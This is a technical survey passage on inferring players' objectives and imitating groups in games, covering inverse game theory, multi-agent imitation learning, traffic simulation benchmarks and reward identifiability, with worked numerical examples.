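The game-based method was closest on both speeds but furthest off on both distances. Mehr and colleagues think the distances vary more and are harder to predict. But one of those distances, in the last row, is the gap between the two players, where one would expect a model of their interaction to help most. The experiment supports using the inferred costs to predict traffic at this ramp, but it gives less evidence about whether the drivers were in a noisy equilibrium.

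In the journal version, they also tried Peters and colleagues' joint method, which assumes open-loop plans and noise only in the measurements. It overfitted the traffic data and predicted jerky, unrealistic paths. This fits the view that much of the variation came from the drivers, although the open-loop assumption may also have contributed to the poor results.

### Games with a short list of actions

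When the players have only a few actions, the analyst can write the equilibrium conditions as a list of inequalities. Suppose a traffic light always sends one driver and stops the other. If the stopped driver obeys, going must have been at least as bad as waiting, so the collision penalty is at least 1. The analyst can learn only this lower bound from perfectly consistent behaviour, but could estimate the penalty at 10 from the noisy drivers' choices.

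One response is to predict behaviour without settling on a single set of payoffs. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) does this for games without dynamics. Its method uses regret, the amount a player could have gained by changing its action. It predicts the most random joint behaviour whose regret is no greater than the demonstrators' under any payoffs in an allowed family. The prediction is then at least as rational as the demonstrations, whichever payoffs in that family are the true ones.

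Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, estimate payoffs in two-player games with changing states. They develop five methods, each assuming the players behave in a different way, such as full cooperation, a correlated equilibrium or a Nash equilibrium. The analyst has to know which assumption applies and have good estimates of both players' policies.

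The size of a game limits such calculations. Fifty drivers with two options each have about 10¹⁵ joint outcomes, too many to list a payoff for each. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2015) studies games in which a few parameters determine all the payoffs, such as traffic networks where delay depends only on how many drivers use a road. Given a correlated equilibrium in such a game, payoffs that explain it can be found in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game's description. The problem becomes NP-hard if the analyst must also work out which players affect one another, so probably no algorithm solves every case efficiently. Explaining an equilibrium can still be easier than computing one, because the observed behaviour already provides the equilibrium.

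In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), Goktas and colleagues use this advantage in a method that also covers continuous actions. They pose the problem as a contest between two optimisations. The inner one finds the most profitable change that each player could make while the others behave as observed, and the outer one adjusts the payoffs to make the total gain from such changes as small as possible:

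min over θ, max over u′ of Σ [Jᵢ(u; θ) − Jᵢ(u′ᵢ, u₋ᵢ; θ)]

where J is cost, u the observed behaviour and θ the unknown parameters. A value of zero means that the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. For operator 1, who applied −1 while operator 2 applied −2, the largest possible gain is (1 − q)²/(1 + q). This is 1 at q = 3, 0.17 at q = 0.5 and 0 at the true weight of 1. As with one agent, the analyst has to rule out payoffs of zero everywhere.

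Goktas and colleagues prove that their algorithms run in polynomial time under conditions that make both optimisations tractable. They also extend the approach to recordings that show only some consequences of play. They use it to forecast prices in the Spanish electricity market more accurately than ARIMA, a standard statistical method.

### A 2026 attempt to combine planning and inference

A robot that moves among people has to infer their objectives and then plan with them. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, published a system for both tasks in August 2026. Its planning half generalises the entropic cost equilibrium. Players there pay for being predictable, whereas here they pay for departing from a reference policy, π̃, so that

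π(a | s) ∝ π̃(a | s) exp(−Q(s, a)/λ)

In this formula, a larger λ keeps the player closer to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy goes ahead 20% of the time, but the cost of going is 1 lower than the cost of waiting. With λ = 5 the player goes 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.5 it goes 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues raise λ from 0.5 in open space towards 5 as an agent gets close to an obstacle or another agent, so the agent follows the reference most closely where mistakes are most dangerous.

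The inference half uses a neural network that takes the agents' recent movements and, if available, a map, and outputs each agent's cost weights. Training raises the maximum-entropy probability of each demonstration relative to 30 sampled trajectories from the same starting point. This avoids solving the game repeatedly, but training therefore does not check whether the demonstrations are an equilibrium under the inferred costs. An added penalty is meant to discourage collisions and lane violations. As the paper defines it, the penalty depends only on the demonstrations, so it could not affect the inferred weights. This makes the reported drop from 2 collisions to 0 after adding it hard to interpret.

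Liu and colleagues compared the system with three others: an earlier game-based planner with a fixed λ and a simpler network, Peters and colleagues' open-loop method, and a planner that assumes the other agents keep moving at constant velocity. Each cell gives the number of collisions in 50 trials, followed by the average distance from the true positions.

| Simulated task | New system | Fixed-λ planner | Open-loop game | Constant velocity |
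|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents swap places | 0; 0.13 | 0; 0.15 | 0; 0.12 | 0; 0.12 |
| 4 agents swap places | 2; 3.21 | 3; 3.27 | 6; 7.25 | 2; 5.22 |
| 20 agents swap places | 4; 18.63 | 7; 21.35 | 15; 32.44 | 12; 28.92 |
| 5 cars at a ramp | 0; 11.03 | 2; 13.20 | 3; 16.09 | 6; 15.26 |

With two agents, even the constant-velocity planner did as well as the other methods. In larger groups, the new system and the fixed-λ planner were clearly more accurate than the other two. The differences between the first two were small compared with the variation between trials, and there were too few collisions to distinguish them. Errors grew steeply with the number of agents, so no method came close to reproducing the paths of 20 agents.

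The paper also reports errors in the inferred weights, but these are unusable because they reach 6.51, when the error as the paper defines it cannot exceed 2. The demonstrations in these tests came from a simulator. Liu and colleagues also trained the system on demonstrations that people gave with a joystick, then ran it on two small wheeled robots that shared a space with a person. Each planning step took 35 milliseconds on average, fast enough to update the plan ten times a second.

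## Can a group be imitated without knowing what its members want?

Estimating every player's objective takes a lot of computation, and the answer depends on how the analyst thinks the players respond to one another. Someone who only wants simulated drivers or robots that behave like recorded ones could instead copy all the players at once. Song, Ren and colleagues did this in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) by extending Ho and Ermon's adversarial method to groups.

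### One classifier per player

Each player i has a policy and a classifier Dᵢ(s, aᵢ), which estimates the probability that an action came from the learned policy rather than from the expert. The learned policies act together in the environment. Training adjusts the classifiers to raise the following sum over players, and the policies to lower it:

Σ ( E_learners[log Dᵢ(s, aᵢ)] + E_experts[log(1 − Dᵢ(s, aᵢ))] )

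With one player, this is Ho and Ermon's method. An analyst who knows how the players' interests relate can build that knowledge into the classifiers. If the players are a team with one shared reward, a single classifier scores all their actions together. If two players have exactly opposite rewards, the analyst can design the classifier around the fact that an expert does at least as well against a learner as against another expert. Without such knowledge, each player gets a separate classifier.

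This choice matters if, for example, the two drivers at the ramp obey a traffic light that the learners cannot see. Separate classifiers would then accept learners who each go at random half the time, but a classifier that receives both actions together would detect that the learners sometimes go at the same time.

In one of Song and colleagues' tests, an agent that knew the goal but couldn't move had to direct another that could move but didn't know the goal. The team version of their method matched the experts after 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning was still far behind with 400. In another test, simulated walkers carried a plank over bumpier ground and with lighter weights than in the ten demonstrations. Cloned teams failed 39.8% of the time and adversarially trained teams 26.2%. The method also did better than cloning in competitive games, but each learned player faced a cloned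 opponent with a fixed policy, not one that searched for weaknesses.

The theory behind the method compares each learner with its expert while experts fill all the other roles. But nobody can run the experts during training, so the practical algorithm fills those roles with other learners. The theory also assumes that the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium. Yu and colleagues add that the training signal fades as the learners improve, as it does with a single agent.

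### A perfect copy that a rival can exploit

Suppose two firms choose a high or a low price in every round, and both keep their prices high. Each earns 3 a round, for a total of 30 with a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that undercuts the other earns 5 once. Its rival then charges the low price forever, so the undercutter earns 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 9 = 14. Neither firm gains by undercutting, so this is an equilibrium.

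Because the threat works, neither firm ever carries it out, and the records contain only high prices. A clone that always keeps its price high matches these records exactly. But a rival that undercuts this clone earns 5 in every round, or 50 in total, which is 20 more than it would earn by keeping its own price high.

The clone's response to a price cut depends on how the programmer handles missing data. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of cloning in which the clone chooses at random in any state missing from the records. This clone fits the records as well as the other clone does, but undercutting it would gain only 2. The undercutter would earn 5 once and an average of 3 a round afterwards, for a total of 32.

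A learner that knew the firms' payoffs could work out a suitable punishment instead of copying one. However, constant high prices reveal little about the payoffs after a price cut. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that a single observed equilibrium can leave such payoffs almost unrestricted.

### The value gap and the regret gap

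Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each user after learning from an earlier version's recommendations. Let Jᵢ(σ) be user i's expected total reward when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and Jᵢ(σ, φ) the reward when user i alone departs from them according to some rule φ. Then

value gap = max over i of [Jᵢ(expert) − Jᵢ(learner)]

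regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)]

regret gap = regret(learner) − regret(expert)

The value gap is the most that any user loses when the copy replaces the expert and everyone obeys. Regret is the most that any user can gain by disobeying, and it is zero in a correlated equilibrium. For the two firms, the value gap is 30 − 30 = 0. The regret is 20 for the clones that always keep their prices high and 0 for the original firms, so the regret gap is 20.

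Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts, which for the firms are

(50 − 14) + (14 − 30) + (30 − 30) = 20

The first part is how much more undercutting earns against the clone than against the real firm. The second is what undercutting would have gained against the real firm, which is −16 here. The last is the value gap, the only part that ordinary imitation controls.

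Tang and colleagues prove that a learner with no regret gap under any possible reward has no value gap either, but that the reverse is false. A learner can match the frequency of every state and joint action and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

The value gap is still the right measure when the players cannot deviate, as with a team of robots under one operator. The single-agent bounds then apply if the learner treats the group's joint action as one action. For a game of H steps and a training error of ε, the value gap is at most proportional to H²ε with joint cloning and to Hε with joint inverse reinforcement learning.

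To close the regret gap, the learner has to know what the expert would do after a deviation. It can learn this from the records if the expert visits every state. Let β be the smallest share of visits that any state receives, and u the loss from one wrong step, as in DAgger's bound. Joint cloning then has a regret gap of at most about εuH/β. With ε = 0.001, u = 1, H = 100 and β = 0.01, this is 10, ignoring constants. Joint inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound, and Tang and colleagues prove that neither bound can be improved in general. Practice in the environment helps a single learner recover from its own mistakes, but it doesn't show how the expert would have responded to a deviation.

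Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove the factor 1/β. This would reduce the 10 to 0.1 for an equally small training error. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that deviators would visit often, so it still needs records of every state. BLADES doesn't need these records because it tries out deviations and queries the expert for recommendations in the states they lead to. Both algorithms have to go through every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

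*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that recording only the states is not enough, even if the experts visit all of them. In its example, two sets of policies visit three states equally often, but one earns 2/3 per step on average and the other loses 1.

Bergerault and colleagues also find a favourable case, in which each expert's policy is best whatever the other players do. In that case, if n players are cloned with error ε, no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. For two players with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.4, where total rewards range from −10 to 10. The firms' policy does not meet the condition, because undercutting is better against a rival that never punishes. For other games, they add a term to the limit for how sharply a player's best response can change when the other players' policies change slightly.

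### How many demonstrations does an equilibrium take?

Freihaut and colleagues were the first to calculate how much data a learner needs to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their main analysis covers two-player zero-sum games. They measure success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

The amount of data cloning needs depends on a coverage ratio, C. To define it, suppose one player best-responds to the clone's policy while the real expert fills the other role. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often this pair would visit a state to how often that state appears in the recordings. If the pair would spend half their time in a state that makes up 1% of the recordings, C is at least 50. With N recordings, cloning has a Nash gap of at most a constant times C/√N. C is infinite if a best response leads to a state the experts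 never visit. Freihaut and colleagues construct such a game and prove that no method can learn its equilibrium from recordings alone, even with unlimited data and known dynamics.

The recordings sometimes need to cover even deviations that would lose against the real experts, because an opponent may profit from them against a clone. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) show this with a three-state game in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. From the starting state, player 2 can move to a harmless state or to one where the two play a guessing game that favours player 1. An expert player 2 never chooses the guessing game, so a clone of player 1 never learns how to play it, and player 2 can profit by going there. Similarly, a firm that undercuts loses 16 against its real rival but gains 20 against the clone.

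The recordings must therefore cover best responses to any policy the learner might end up with. If C_max is the coverage ratio for all of these, every method that relies on recordings needs at least about C_max/ε² of them in the worst case to reach a Nash gap of ε. Cloning needs at most about C_max²/ε², so no other such method has a worst-case data requirement that grows more slowly as ε shrinks.

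If the learner can ask the experts questions, it no longer depends on this coverage. The table compares cloning with three algorithms from the two papers, leaving out factors for the size and length of the game.

| Method | Access to the experts | Expert data needed | Increase in data to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings only | C_max²/ε² | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Questions, plus a program that computes best responses | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
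| MURMAIL | Questions | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Questions | 1/ε² | 4 times |

MAIL-WARM lets the expert play one role and uses artificial rewards to train the other player to reach each state in turn. It records what the expert does in those states, swaps the roles and clones both experts from the new data. In the price example, this would mean undercutting the real firm to see how it reacts. Freihaut and colleagues tested the algorithms in a race between two players on a grid of nine squares. The Nash gap of plain cloning did not shrink as the data grew, while MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced it steadily. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries to the expert than MURMAIL.

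These results treat every state as unrelated to the others, which is impractical in large games. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe states and actions by features, so a learner can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. For example, if the firms' records include retaliation against small discounts, a clone that treats small and large price cuts alike could learn to punish both. On the same grid, cloning still failed with hand-designed features but succeeded with features from a neural network. Because good features are hard to find in advance, Viano and colleagues also developed a version that asks questions. The number of questions depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

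They tested a neural-network version on Connect Four, which the first player can always win with perfect play. Both the clone and the new method learned to play as the first player from the moves of a perfect solver. Against an opponent trained to exploit it, the clone never won, while the new method won 21% of games. Against a moderately noisy solver, the clone won 21% and the new method 81%, and against the noisiest solver they won 54% and 97%. The clone had copied perfect play but played poorly once an opponent departed from the usual sequences of moves.

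*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) shows the same problem in populations so large that only their overall distribution matters. The bound on what a member can gain by deviating grows exponentially with the length of the game for cloning, and with the square of the length for adversarial imitation.

### Simulated traffic

Traffic simulation is the main practical use of group imitation. Developers of self-driving cars need other road users to test their cars against, and models trained on recorded driving can supply them. Researchers usually compare these models on a public benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *ECoSim* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. From the start of a recorded scene, a model simulates up to 128 road users for 8 seconds and produces 32 possible futures. The score uses these simulated futures to estimate how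 probable the real one is on nine features of movement, interaction and position on the road. Collisions carry extra weight, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 2025 test scores of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, 0.7200 for VBD and 0.7145 for its own model, which lets people control how the simulated road users behave. SMART-R1 leads VBD by 0.11 on the road features and 0.08 on movement, but by only 0.03 on interaction.

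A model can score higher for realism and still drive worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a small imitation model, trained on 52 days of human driving, with cars that learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves. The imitation model scored higher (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more and completed fewer of its trips. The benchmark scores only some of the road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds collision and off-road rates for all moving road users. Some developers now train on the benchmark's score, as in *RLFTSim* (2026), which makes a higher score weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic in ways the score doesn't measure.

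These scores are weak evidence of how the models react when another car behaves unusually. The benchmark compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, so reactions to unusual behaviour affect the score only as often as such behaviour occurs in the recordings. A model could score well even if its cars drive into one that stops in the middle of a junction, or brake for every car that pushes in. A self-driving system tuned against cars that always brake might learn to push in, as a rival might learn to undercut the cloned firm, and then meet human drivers who don't brake.

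Controllable models can stage such encounters. *ECoSim*, for instance, creates rare situations by giving road users behaviour taken from others in similar settings. But a staged encounter has no recorded future to compare with, so the benchmark cannot score how the surrounding cars respond. To score those responses, researchers would need recordings of people reacting to similar behaviour, or experiments in which human drivers face the unusual car in a driving simulator.

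## How much of the objectives does behaviour reveal?

A cloned driver fails in situations that the recordings leave out. An inferred objective is meant to cover those situations too, but it can do so only if the recordings determine it. An objective is identifiable if ideal, unlimited data would determine it, apart from changes that don't matter. Some objectives in the earlier examples were not identifiable. The two operators' corrections, for example, could have come from selfish players or from a team. More corrections of the same kind would not have helped to tell which, but data from a different setting sometimes does.

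### Rewards that cancel out

In Suga's example, one term of the cost depended only on the object's starting position, so it had no effect on the best control. Markov decision processes have an equivalent. Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. Give each place a number, its potential Φ, which is 0 for A and 10 for B. Then add this amount to the reward for every step from s to s′:

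γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step from A to B now adds 9 to the reward, staying at B subtracts 1, a step from B to A subtracts 10, and staying at A adds nothing. Later losses cancel the bonus for moving to B. An agent that moves to B and stays there loses 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9. An agent that moves to B and comes straight back loses 10 one step later, which is also 9 after discounting. Overall, every path from A gains nothing and every path from B loses 10, so the additions do not change which policy is best.

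In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this potential shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the rewards and transition probabilities are. They also proved that the only other change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy in every Markov decision process is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Noisy behaviour does not expose shaping either. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and in the maximum-entropy model the choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisy agent's policy when the analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise level. Choose any value v(s) for each state. With a noise level of 1, exactly one reward then fits:

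r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 10 values of v can be anything, because the behaviour contains no information about them.

### When another setting helps

The additions for A and B cancel only if the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent's discount factor is 0.5, going to B and staying there earns an extra 9 and then loses a discounted total of only 1. An analyst whose candidate reward contained these additions would expect more trips to B than the agent makes, and could reject the candidate. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes next. If they don't, a bonus for being in a particular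 state cannot influence any choice, however patient the agent is. Analysts can rarely change a person's patience, but raising the chance that a task ends at each step has the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

Whether a change in the dynamics helps reveal an agent's objectives depends on what the reward is for. Ng and colleagues proved that the additions cancel under any transition probabilities if the reward is for the actual step from one state to the next. In that case, they also don't make predictions worse, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Cao and colleagues instead consider rewards for taking an action in a state, whatever happens next. Suppose attempts to move between A and B start to fail half the time, but the reward or penalty for each attempt stays the same. An agent that keeps trying to reach B and then stays there now gains 8.2 from the additions, so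 they no longer cancel.

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine such a reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if potentials can be chosen for each environment so that shaping changes the reward identically in both. Suppose there is a third place, C, and the environments differ only in whether certain moves end in B or C. Shaping with potentials of 0 for A and 10 for both B and C changes the reward identically in both environments, so the ambiguity remains.

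Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check the requirement by calculation. For n states, a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. There are 2n potentials to rule out, n for each environment, but the required rank is one lower because no data can determine the constant.

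In some problems, behaviour in a single setting is enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this in Markov decision processes with deterministic dynamics and maximum-entropy agents, along with an efficient way to test them. Whether the reward can be identified depends on which moves are possible. If the reward depends only on the current place, an agent that can either stay or move between A and B reveals it up to a constant. But if a person works every day and rests every night, and chooses only the kind of work and the kind of rest, their choices cannot reveal whether they prefer work to rest, because adding 5 to the reward for all kinds of work would not change any of those choices.

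Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also let the reward depend on where an action leads, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. A reward of 10 for B and 0 for C has the same average as 0 for B and 10 for C, so both produce the same behaviour. If the action later always leads to B, it earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Rewards for outcomes that never occur can take any value without affecting behaviour.

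Skalse and colleagues prove that a noisy agent's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and this kind of redistribution, and that a perfectly optimal policy reveals even less. They point out that ambiguity is a problem only if the rewards that fit the data imply different answers to the question being asked. All of these rewards lead to a good policy in the original environment, but they can lead to different policies in a new one.

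Adding demonstrators can also narrow the possibilities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues keep every reward under which each demonstrator's losses stay within a declared limit, and prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges this set. In the earlier example, one agent's choices allowed route A to be better by up to 0.6, or route B by up to 0.2. A second agent that takes route A 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05 reduces these limits to 0.5 and 0.06. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the remaining rewards can all lead to the best policy, even if no demonstrator comes close to following it.

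### One equilibrium, many games

In a game, the objectives also include the payoffs of joint actions that nobody took. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In their version, each hunter receives 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently.

If an analyst sees both hunters hunt stag every time and assumes a Nash equilibrium, the analyst can infer only that neither hunter would have gained by being the only one to switch to hare. This gives one inequality per hunter, which compares two of that hunter's four payoffs and leaves the other two unconstrained. The feasible set, meaning all the payoffs that fit the record, therefore contains very different games. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in the true game and in two others that fit equally well.

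| | True game | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts stag while the other hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Hunts hare while the other hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without random choices | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Both stag; one stag and one hare |

If one hunter commits to hunting hare, the other does best in the true game to hunt hare too, earning 1 instead of 0, but in both alternative games does best to keep hunting stag.

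The problem grows with the number of players. Five players with two actions each have 32 joint actions, but each player's inequality still compares only two of that player's 32 payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the payoffs that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would exclude both alternatives in the table, but an analyst who has seen only one equilibrium doesn't know the others. Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in large games.

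### How much data does it take to find the feasible set?

Even the feasible set can be hard to find from a limited record. Suppose hunter 2 always hunts stag. If hunter 1 does too, hunting stag must be at least as good for hunter 1 as hunting hare. But if hunter 1 hunts hare once in a million hunts, an exact equilibrium requires the two actions to be equally good for hunter 1, because players mix only between equally good actions. These two cases allow very different payoffs, but a thousand observations will almost never distinguish them.

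In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) use an example of this kind to prove that no finite number of observations is always enough when two players follow an exact equilibrium. One solution is to assume that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, an analyst needs about 300 observations for a 95% chance of seeing a given action that is played 1% of the time.

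The other solution is to accept approximate equilibria, in which a player could gain up to α by switching. To find the set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the analyst then needs a number of observations proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

where n is the number of actions per player. Halving α doubles the requirement, and halving ε quadruples it. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that a simple one does as well when ε is small. It treats the observed frequencies as the players' true strategies and keeps all the payoffs for which these are an approximate equilibrium.

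These results concern how quickly an analyst can find the set of games that fit the observed behaviour, not how large that set is. Even a perfect estimate contains all of those games, including the one where every payoff is zero.

### Does noise make the game clear?

Noisy players reveal more because they sometimes take every action, and how often they do so depends on the payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which both hunters have the same payoffs but different precision, 0.5 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2. Hunter 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 89%. Let X be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and Y the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. Each hunter's log-odds of choosing stag, divided by the precision, must equal the average advantage of stag:

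0.89X − 0.11Y = 2.58

0.78X − 0.22Y = 2.14

The solution is X ≈ 3 and Y ≈ 1, as in the true game, which rules out both alternatives in the table. The analyst has to know both precisions and that the hunters have the same payoffs. If the hunters were equally noisy and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and would leave X and Y undetermined.

Even in the favourable case, the equations determine only the differences in payoff between a hunter's own actions. Adding 100 to a hunter's payoff whenever the other hunts stag would not change anyone's choices. The record therefore shows how each hunter responds to the other, but not how much each benefits from the other's choice.

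Freihaut and Ramponi also state that entropy makes the equilibrium unique, which is true in zero-sum games and when players are noisy enough, but not in general. If both hunters have a precision of 4, the stag hunt has three equilibria in which both hunters choose stag with the same probability, which is about 3%, 13% or almost 100%. The two drivers at the ramp also had three equilibria at a precision of 1.

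An analyst can calculate X and Y even if the game has more than one equilibrium, because the calculation uses only each hunter's response to the other's recorded behaviour. But predicting what new hunters will do can require a unique equilibrium. An analyst who knows that X = 3 and Y = 1 still can't tell whether a new pair with a precision of 4 will hunt stag almost always or almost never.

For noisy players in a two-player Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a number of observations of this order is enough:

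γ²R²SAB / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴)

Here S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players, R is the largest possible reward and ε is the tolerated Nash gap. Δ is the smallest probability with which either player takes any action. The bound assumes that the analyst can sample every state and joint action at will. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16, so inferring the objectives of players who rarely make mistakes may require far more data. AB is the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

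### The rival's behaviour blurs the payoffs

The equations for the hunters average over what the other hunter does because the value of an action can depend on what the other agent does. For example, a firm with precision 1 might be deciding whether to enter a market. Entering is worth 1 if its rival stays out and −1 if the rival also enters, and staying out is worth 0. If the rival enters half the time, entering is worth 0 on average, so the firm's log-odds of entering are 0. If the rival enters a fifth of the time, entering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the log-odds are 0.6.

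Let a be the unknown payoff when the rival stays out and b the payoff when it enters. The two situations give

0.5a + 0.5b = 0

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.6

The analyst cannot use the first equation alone to distinguish the true payoffs from a = b = 0, which would mean the firm doesn't care about the rival. The second equation alone fits a = b = 0.6 just as well as the true payoffs. Together, the equations give the true payoffs, a = 1 and b = −1. In Freihaut and Ramponi's terms, single-agent methods can recover a player's average reward for each action, but not the separate rewards that went into the average.

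The rival's two policies also have to differ enough that a small measurement error doesn't greatly change the solution. Suppose the rival enters 50% of the time in one market and 48% in another, and the firm enters 50% and 51% of the time, giving log-odds of 0 and 0.04. If the analyst measures the firm's second figure as 52%, the log-odds appear to be 0.08, and the solution becomes a = 2 and b = −2. With rival policies of 50% and 20%, the same 0.04 error in the log-odds would have changed a only from 1 to 1.07.

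### Two problems with separate remedies

In a dynamic game, the analyst faces both potential shaping and averaging. Liu and Lin (2026) prove in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that each problem requires a different kind of data. Shaping is possible because a change in current profit can offset a change in the value of the future. Ruling it out requires markets with different transition laws, meaning different probabilities of the next state given everyone's actions. Undoing the averaging requires markets in which the rivals follow different policies. A subsidy that makes a rival enter more often changes the rival's policy but not the transition law.

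Liu and Lin assume that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, and that the firm's payoffs are the same in all the markets. If those payoffs can depend in any way on the state, the firm's own action and the rivals' actions, the analyst needs at least two transition laws and at least

(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

rival policies, where M is the number of states and B the number of joint actions available to the rivals. With suitable choices, these minimum numbers are also enough to identify the payoffs up to a constant.

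For a single rival that either enters or stays out, the formula gives three policies, whatever the number of states. Two were enough in the entry example because it had no states. To see what two policies can miss, suppose a market is either busy or quiet. Under one policy the rival enters 50% of the time when the market is busy and 60% when it is quiet, and under another it enters 20% and 40% of the time. The firm's loss doesn't depend on its own action. In a busy market it loses 0.8, plus another 2 if the rival enters. In a quiet market it loses 3 if the rival enters and nothing otherwise.

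The average loss is 1.8 in both kinds of market under the first policy and 1.2 in both under the second. The firm cannot reduce the loss by steering towards one kind of market, so the loss does not affect its choices, whatever the transition law. A third policy could reveal the loss if the rival entered 50% of the time in busy markets and 20% in quiet ones. The average losses would then be 1.8 and 0.6, and the firm would have a reason to prefer quiet markets.

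Assumptions about the rivals can greatly reduce the number of policies needed. The table shows how many are needed for five rivals that each enter or stay out, with two transition laws and at least 32 states.

| Assumption about the rivals' effect on the firm's payoff | Rival policies needed |
|---|---|
| Each additional rival has the same effect | 3 |
| Each rival has its own effect, and the effects add up | 7 |
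| Every combination of rivals can have its own effect | 33 |

Under either of the first two assumptions, one transition law can be enough, but the analyst may then need more rival policies. If the effects are additive and the firm has two actions, the analyst then needs at least 12 rival policies instead of 7, and a suitable set of 13 is enough.

Once the analyst has identified the firm's payoffs, they can predict its best response to any given rival policy under new conditions. Predicting the new equilibrium also requires the rivals' payoffs.

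### Identified but barely measured

Even with enough different policies, the estimate can be poor if the policies are too similar. Rival entry rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% count as three different policies, but the firm would respond to them in almost the same way. Liu and Lin prove that when all the observed policies are within a distance η of a common baseline, the amount of data needed to estimate effects that involve one rival at a time grows at least in proportion to 1/η². If the policies differ a tenth as much, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data.

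Effects that depend on two rivals jointly are even harder to infer, and the requirement grows as 1/η⁴. In Liu and Lin's model, the rivals randomise independently, so an analyst can detect a joint effect only when both change their behaviour. Suppose two rivals each enter 50% of the time in one market and 60% of the time in another. The probability that both enter rises from 25% to 36%. The rivals' separate effects add up to 10 of these 11 percentage points, so only 1 provides information about the joint effect. Adding more transition laws does not change these rates.

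The usual way of reporting uncertainty can hide the problem, because analysts who use the economists' two-step method often treat the choice probabilities estimated in the first step as exact. In Liu and Lin's simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, 95% confidence intervals computed this way contained the true values of effects involving the rivals only 75% to 78% of the time. Liu and Lin instead keep every set of payoffs that the data do not reject, allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities. This method had the right coverage with 8,000 markets but not with 500.

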